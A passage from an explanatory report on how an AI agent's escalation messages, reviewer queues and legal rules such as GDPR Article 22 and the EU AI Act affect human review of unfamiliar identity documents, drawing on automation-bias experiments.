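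The design of the form can still bias reviewers toward one decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a reviewer can refuse the newcomer's certificate with one click but has to write a memo to accept it, the office should expect more refusals.

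### "Validation failed" or "type not recognised"

When the agent can't find the newcomer's registry on its list, it might send the reviewer the message "validation failed" or "type not recognised". Only the first suggests that the agent found something wrong with the certificate. A reviewer who reads it may start looking for signs of forgery, and an unfamiliar certificate has many features that could be mistaken for them.

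No published experiment seems to have compared these messages for documents. The closest evidence again comes from face matching. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed students pairs of photos labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", as a border gate's software might label them. In the first two experiments, each with 30 students, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent were "unresolved". The table shows how often the students recognised that two photos showed the same person.

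| Label on a genuine pair | Told to ignore the labels | Told to check carefully |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 81% | 85% |
| "Unresolved" | 76% | 74% |
| "Different" | 72% | 66% |

The labels influenced students even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels. Students who had to check carefully wrongly rejected 34 per cent of genuine pairs labelled "different", compared with 26 per cent of those labelled "unresolved". (The smaller gap in the other experiment was not statistically significant.) The "different" label hardly helped these students catch impostors. They spotted 70 per cent of false pairs labelled "different" and 69 per cent of those labelled "unresolved".

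In a third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first gave students feedback and only correct or "unresolved" labels, so that they learned to trust the software. Compared with correct labels, wrong labels then lowered accuracy by 25 points on genuine pairs and 39 points on false pairs. A generally reliable agent may therefore mislead reviewers more when its message is wrong.

If the message "validation failed" raised wrongful refusals of certificates by the same 8 percentage points, it would add about 30 (0.95 × 0.08 × 400) to the cost of each referral in the example, raising it from 98 to 128. Results from students comparing faces are weak evidence of how officials treat birth certificates, but changing an error message takes almost no effort.

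Even a neutral handover message can change people's decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients whose breathing failure could have any combination of three causes. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. One group then saw all the AI's predictions for each patient. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

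| On the predictions likely to mislead | No AI | Prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the misleading predictions prevented most of the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues think some may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it didn't mean that. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also have contributed. In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used such tools at work missed only slightly more needed treatments than they had without AI.

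The agent's report on the newcomer could have the same effect. If it shows green ticks for her passport and address but "referred to you" beside the issuer, the reviewer may count the missing tick against her.

A handover message helped in a simpler task. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photos that the AI had been unsure about contained an animal. With no message, they were right 58.4 per cent of the time. A message stating only that the AI had deferred raised accuracy to 61.9 per cent, perhaps because people looked harder. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy on average. On photos the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent under the other messages. An agent that does not trust its own verdict should therefore probably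 not show it to the reviewer.

### Queues

Human reviewers are of little use to applicants who can't reach them. During the pandemic, many American states used the company ID.me to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits. Claimants whose automated check failed could make a video call to a human reviewer. Two congressional committees reported in 2022 that the average wait for a call had exceeded four hours in 14 states in 2021. Claimants could go without benefits until they got through.

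Cases that need more than a call can take far longer. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the US tax agency, reported that the agency took an average of 676 days to resolve identity theft victims' cases in the 2024 fiscal year. Many victims were waiting for refunds. The figure shows how bad a backlog of manual identity work can get, but it isn't an estimate of the newcomer's wait, because checking a certificate is simpler than resolving identity theft.

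In the example, the loss from escalation is only 2 lower than the loss from acceptance. If each extra day of waiting adds 2 to the newcomer's loss, one day removes the advantage, and ten days raise the loss under escalation from 40 to 60. An office with such reviewers should escalate her certificate only if it can decide quickly or protect her while she waits.

### Authority to go outside the form

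A reviewer who gets the newcomer's certificate in time still can't help her if their own screen has the same list of registries and no way to override it. British passport examiners, by contrast, can ask an applicant for other evidence in place of a core document such as a birth certificate, under *Supporting documents not available v20.0*.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also supports human review. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to register the newcomer would probably qualify. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand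 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An office does not avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything the agent recommends. Guidance from European data protection authorities calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an agent's "validation failed" result could be an automated decision if reviewers nearly always refuse after seeing it.

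Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

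The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and selecting job applicants. Ordinary residence registration is not clearly on it, so the newcomer's protection may depend on which office she is dealing with. The duties don't apply yet, though Article 22 of the GDPR does. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

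### What to send the reviewer

The evidence on reviewers suggests what an escalated case should contain:

- The document itself, as a full-size image of both sides, with a way for the reviewer to see the original. Most of the Home Office's checks involve touching, tilting or lighting the paper.
- The exact reason for the parse failure. For the newcomer, this would be "registry not on our list; certificate gives no day or month of birth; holder has one name". Fysh and Bindemann's results are a reason to avoid "failed" when the agent has found nothing wrong.
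- What the agent checked and what it could not check, for example "name and birth year match passport; registry not yet contacted". The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study may have treated a missing answer as a "no", so the agent should state that the missing check is not evidence against the certificate. It should leave out its own verdict, which lowered accuracy in the wildlife test, and any percentage that nobody has measured.
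- A deadline for the decision, based on what each day of waiting costs the applicant. The case should go to another reviewer if the office misses it. The newcomer should not lose her application because of a backlog, as some flagged Texas voters could lose their registration by missing a letter.
- What applies until then, such as a provisional registration, with its limits and expiry date. The newcomer should get the same information in writing.
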